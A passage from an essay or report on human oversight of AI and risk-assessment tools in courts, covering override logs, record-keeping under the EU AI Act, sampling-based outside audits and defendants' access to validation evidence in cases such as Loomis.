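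Green's second step is arguably too sweeping. The Los Angeles law students caught most of their assistant's errors, and the best bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed the tool they overrode. People's ability to oversee AI seems to depend on the task and on who is doing it. This weakens his general claim but not his proposal, because he asks agencies for this kind of evidence. The Los Angeles court could come close to meeting his requirement, but a court that wanted AI advice on who should win a case could not.

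Another objection is that delay also harms people. The Los Angeles court was already granting judgments it should have refused, and if a review of the assistant takes two years, people will keep losing such cases during that time. An agency should therefore compare a tool with current practice rather than perfection, and it could begin a small supervised trial before the full review ends.

Democratic approval doesn't guarantee quality either. Kentucky required risk assessment by law, yet much of its effect on judges faded. A one-time review will also miss later changes in the law, the population or the model. Green's proposal would therefore need repeated tests and a power to withdraw approval.

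Johann Laux, a critic of the AI Act's awareness rule, accepts in a 2023 article that overseers are unreliable but argues for designing institutions around that fact, much as democracies limit the power of officials they do not fully trust. His suggestions include collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Courts already work this way in part, since judges give reasons and higher courts review them. However, an appeal helps only someone who can tell that a score or an AI-written summary was wrong.

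Green's argument is most persuasive when the fault is in the data, because an institution with thousands of records can detect such a fault, while a judge cannot detect it from one file.

### Records, audits and access to the evidence

#### Override logs

A useful log would include the tool's version, what it showed and when, what the judge decided, and why the judge followed or overrode the tool. If the court asks for a provisional view before the judge sees the tool's output, the log should include that too. Staff could later add the outcome, such as whether the person came back to court.

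Existing rules only partly cover record-keeping. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep these records for a period suited to the system's purpose, of at least six months. If a tool predicts reoffending within two years, a court that kept the records for only six months would delete them long before it could tell whether the predictions were right. The Act also does not require the records to include the judge's reasons. Williams notes that New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and staff as records open to audit. In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy in 2025 that requires its district courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result.

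Time stamps don't always show how carefully a judge reviewed an AI tool's output. Fifty seconds is too short to read a 40-page AI memo properly, but a judge who confirms a risk score after five seconds may have studied the file the night before. Patterns across hundreds of cases are more informative, especially if approvals become faster while the tool's error rate stays the same.

Logs could also make over-reliance worse if court managers use them to rank judges by how often they override the tool. Judges may see such rankings as a threat to their independence. France has made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide. A court could let auditors study individual records but publish only totals, though in a court with two judges, readers could still infer a good deal about each judge from the totals.

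#### Outside audits

The Dutch inspectorate's investigation of OxRec is a good argument for outside audits. No judge could have found the tool's programming errors from a single report, but the inspectors could because they had access to the formula. Williams cites research suggesting that auditors who can see only a system's outputs will miss some of its failures.

An audit should include randomly chosen cases in which the judge agreed with the tool. If it examines only overrides and complaints, it will miss the errors that nobody noticed. The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose 2% of the cases in which judge and tool agree contain a serious error. The chance that a sample of n cases includes none of them is

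0.98ⁿ.

An audit of 22 cases, the number of forms that San Francisco's sheriff's staff reviewed in 2025, would have a 64% chance of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditors would need to review 149 cases.

Even a large audit needs someone who is required to act on its findings. *Ewert* is a useful model. Under its reasoning, an institution that keeps using a tool unchanged after receiving evidence of a problem would be failing to take reasonable steps. A court could specify the consequence in advance in its contract with the developer, for instance that it will suspend the tool if predictions for any large group are off by more than ten percentage points.

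#### What parties can see

Loomis could see his COMPAS scores and the answers they were based on, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. He could not see how the answers were weighted, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the usual test for scientific evidence at a trial, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not consider this argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

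Keeping the formula secret does not justify withholding evidence about how well it works. A table showing how many people with each score were arrested again reveals nothing about the formula's weights, and ProPublica tested COMPAS without knowing them. A defendant like Loomis could have used such a table for Wisconsin, broken down by sex and ethnicity, with the number of people in each group. If the state had no such table, his lawyer could at least have asked the judge to disregard the score.

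Idaho has gone much further for tools used before trial. A 2019 law requires the data and records behind such a tool to be open to public inspection, and it lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. Developers cannot use trade secrecy to block this access in a criminal case. The law does not cover sentencing, so it would not have helped someone in Loomis's position.

The EU's rules provide less direct access. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider's technical documentation must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups it will be used on, but the provider prepares this documentation for regulators. People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in them. That would tell a defendant that a score contributed to the decision, but not necessarily that the tool overestimates the risk of people like him. The simplest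 solution is for courts to publish their validation results, so that people don't have to request them.

Publishing the results would not help much if nobody on the defence side could interpret them. A public defender with five minutes for a bail hearing can't analyse a calibration table, and people without a lawyer are even less able to. A public defender's office could have a statistician study each tool once and write a page of arguments for its lawyers to use in every case. For text tools, the parties need to know that the judge used one. The lawyers in the CorMedix case could recognise false quotations without knowing where they came from, but a party challenging a missing ruling or a mistranslated sentence would benefit from knowing which database or recording to check.
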